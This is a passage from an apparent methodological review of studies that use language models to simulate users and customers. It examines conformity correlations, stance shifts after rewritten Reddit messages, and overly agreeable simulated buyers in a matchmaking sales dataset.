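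Chuang and colleagues conclude that simulated users are more easily influenced by their partners than real users are. The public posts fit that conclusion, since the observed correlation exceeds the expected one by 0.13 for simulated users and 0.08 for real ones. For private ratings, the excess is about 0.08 for simulated users and 0.09 for real ones, so the simulated users' stronger correlation may come entirely from regression to the mean. Subtracting correlations is a crude correction, and group members' opinions are less independent than the formula assumes because they share a topic.

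The design allows a cleaner test because the researchers paired people at random. On any one topic, a link between a person's change in opinion and the partner's opinion alone would be good evidence of influence. Shuffling partners among people with the same topic would show how strong a link to expect by chance.

The same problem affects a result in the study by Proma and colleagues. They correlated each change in rating with the gap between the peers' average and the user's first rating. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, up to 0.55. They infer that models conform more than people do. The models also changed their ratings more, which supports this inference, but the correlation by itself mixes conformity with regression to the mean. It also doesn't measure how far ratings move, since a user who always moves exactly a tenth of the way towards the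 group would have a correlation of 1.

### Changing one message in a Reddit thread

*Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* deliberately changes the context. Its main data are 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama, each with at least two messages from the user under study. A language model predicts the user's stance with their last message hidden, and the prediction matches the label based on the full conversation 77.6 per cent of the time. The user's earlier messages remain visible, so some of this accuracy may come from repeating a stance already stated in them.

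The researchers then had another model rewrite the last message from someone else in the conversation and predicted the user's stance again. They scored a negative stance as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as +1. Before the rewriting, the average predicted stance was 0.179.

| Change to the other person's message | Average shift in stance | Shift relative to 0.179 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.007 | −4.0% |
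| Explanation that addresses the user's concerns | +0.031 | +17.5% |
| New arguments | +0.080 | +44.8% |
| Replacement by a meme | +0.088 | +49.3% |

The effects look large as percentages because the starting average is close to zero. A shift of 0.080 means that 100 users together moved about eight more steps up than down. In a repeat of the experiment with nuclear energy as the topic, a smaller shift of 0.063 was an 83 per cent change because the average started at 0.077.

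The average shift also doesn't show how often stances changed, because movements in opposite directions cancel. The paper therefore counts transitions among users whose predicted stance was initially negative or neutral. Memes moved 17.6 per cent of this group from neutral to positive, and new arguments moved 4.7 per cent out of the negative class.

Some of these transitions would have happened anyway. When the researchers varied only the temperature or wording of their prompts, 7 to 8 per cent of the stance labels changed in the paraphrase condition and about 13 per cent in the condition with new arguments. These changes mostly cancel out in the average, but every one counts towards the transition rate. A fair estimate would subtract the transitions that occur when the same conversation is run through the simulator twice.

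Whether a change of stance is an error depends on what the new message contains. A paraphrase gives the user no new reason to change their mind, so a simulator should respond as it did before, apart from the variability a real person would also show. The small average shift of −0.007 doesn't establish that the responses stayed the same, since equal shifts up and down would cancel out.

New arguments are different because a sensible person may find them persuasive. The instructions for this condition call for arguments "designed to persuade" the user, and those for memes also aim to change the user's stance. The simulator's prompt includes instructions to predict the stance after the conversation and to consider how arguments and tone might influence it, so a model that never changed its predicted stance would be ignoring its instructions.

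The paper nevertheless calls its revisions "meaning-preserving", based on a check in which three people judged whether the new messages were coherent, followed the intended strategy and stayed on topic. Those judgements support the claim that the revisions did what the researchers intended, but new arguments change a message's meaning. The paper is careful, however, to present the shifts as facts about the simulator and not as forecasts of real opinion.

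Without human responses, we can't tell whether +0.080 is too much, too little or about right. Researchers could find out by randomly showing people with known opinions either the original message or the revised one, then asking for their stance. If the new arguments moved people by only 0.02, the simulator would exaggerate their effect fourfold, whereas if they moved people by 0.15, it would understate it.

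### Customers who pay and customers who don't

Unlike giving an opinion rating, making a purchase costs people money. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents seeking partners for their adult children through a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these parents, 793 paid.

The main test covers 374 conversations, about half of them with buyers. At roughly 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through each one, a language model read the real conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. An annotator model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-point engagement scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). The table gives the share of messages at two of these stages.

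| Stage of the next message | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

One real customer wrote "Busy" where the simulated one asked how much the service cost. On average, simulated non-buyers were 0.40 of a stage too engaged and simulated buyers 0.09. The 0.09 is another average of errors that partly cancel, although Chen calls the simulation of buyers almost exact. Simulated buyers were 0.20 and 0.28 of a stage too engaged at the first two points and 0.20 too little engaged at the last.

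To try to fix this, Chen told the model in 200 conversations that customers may be bored, impatient or uninterested. The last column below weights the two groups by their real numbers, 1,997 non-buyers and 793 buyers.

| Instructions to the simulator | Error for non-buyers | Error for buyers | Error for the real mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play this parent | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.31 |
| Play this parent, who may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | +0.02 |

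The new instructions nearly removed the overall error, but the gap between the two groups only fell from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the model had learned to act uninterested, but not which customers should act that way.

That conclusion sets too high a standard for a simulator. Suppose 100 customers have had identical conversations so far, and half of them will eventually pay. In their next message, 80 per cent of the future buyers and 40 per cent of the others show interest. A perfect simulator that sees only the conversation will show interest 60 per cent of the time for everyone. It will be 20 points too high for non-buyers and 20 points too low for buyers, because the conversation doesn't yet show who will pay. The second row of the table has the same pattern, too high for one group and too low for the other, with little error overall.

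The gap also grew during the conversation, from 0.05 at the first point to 0.71 at the last. Chen describes this as an accumulating failure, but the model always continued a real conversation, so its earlier errors couldn't carry over. The buyers' conversations end at the payment, so the last point often falls just before it, when a real buyer's message is most likely to reveal the decision. To find out how much of the gap is avoidable, researchers could train a simple statistical model on other real conversations to predict the next stage from the conversation history, and measure its gap.

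Comparisons that don't use the eventual outcome give stronger evidence that simulated customers agree too much. After the agent made a sales pitch, 45 per cent of real customers' messages fell into the "considering" stage, compared with 75 per cent of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the shares were 3.5 per cent for real messages and 4.7 per cent for simulated ones. A company that used this simulator to choose between sales tactics would overrate the pitch.

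### Stated intent and an observed decision

The stages describe what customers say, which is only loosely related to whether they buy. In the sample, 16 per cent of buyers' messages expressed resistance, and 22 per cent of non-buyers' messages suggested they were considering the offer. A simulator could therefore reproduce these messages perfectly and still produce the wrong number of sales.

The study uses real payments to sort the customers, but its simulated customers can't pay. Despite its title, it also can't observe a simulated customer leaving, because each comparison is made at a point where the real customer replied, and the model has to reply too.

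To test the decision, researchers could let the conversation run and allow the simulated customer to pay, refuse or stop answering. They could then compare the share who pay with the real 28 per cent, and check whether those who pay correspond to the real customers who paid. Even then, a simulated payment involves no real money, so researchers would need data to establish whether simulated customers pay as real ones do. The same applies to simulated users who say they would share a post or leave a platform.

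Many tests of simulated users leave out refusals. In τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents that handle customer service, the simulated user receives a goal, such as changing a flight, and ends the conversation once the agent has met it. Studies that check such simulators often pay people to pursue an assigned goal too. Chen points out that willingness is then part of the instructions, so neither the people nor the models decide whether they want the flight.

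Such a test can't detect excessive agreement. In the formula for a simulated share, hp + f(1 − p), p here is the share of real customers who accept an offer, h is the share of those acceptances that the simulator reproduces, and f is the share of refusals that it turns into acceptances. When everyone in the test accepts, p is 1 and the term containing f is zero. A simulator that accepts every offer would then have perfect accuracy and totals. The same simulator would be wrong about 72 of 100 customers like those of the matchmaking service, of whom 28 pay.

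Social media records have a similar gap when they contain only people who responded, as MF-LLM's Weibo corpus does. With such data, a simulated user who comments on everything is never marked wrong about whether to comment. This matters to a platform testing whether a warning label stops people from sharing a rumour, because the data leave out people who read the rumour and stayed silent, which is what the label is meant to make more readers do.
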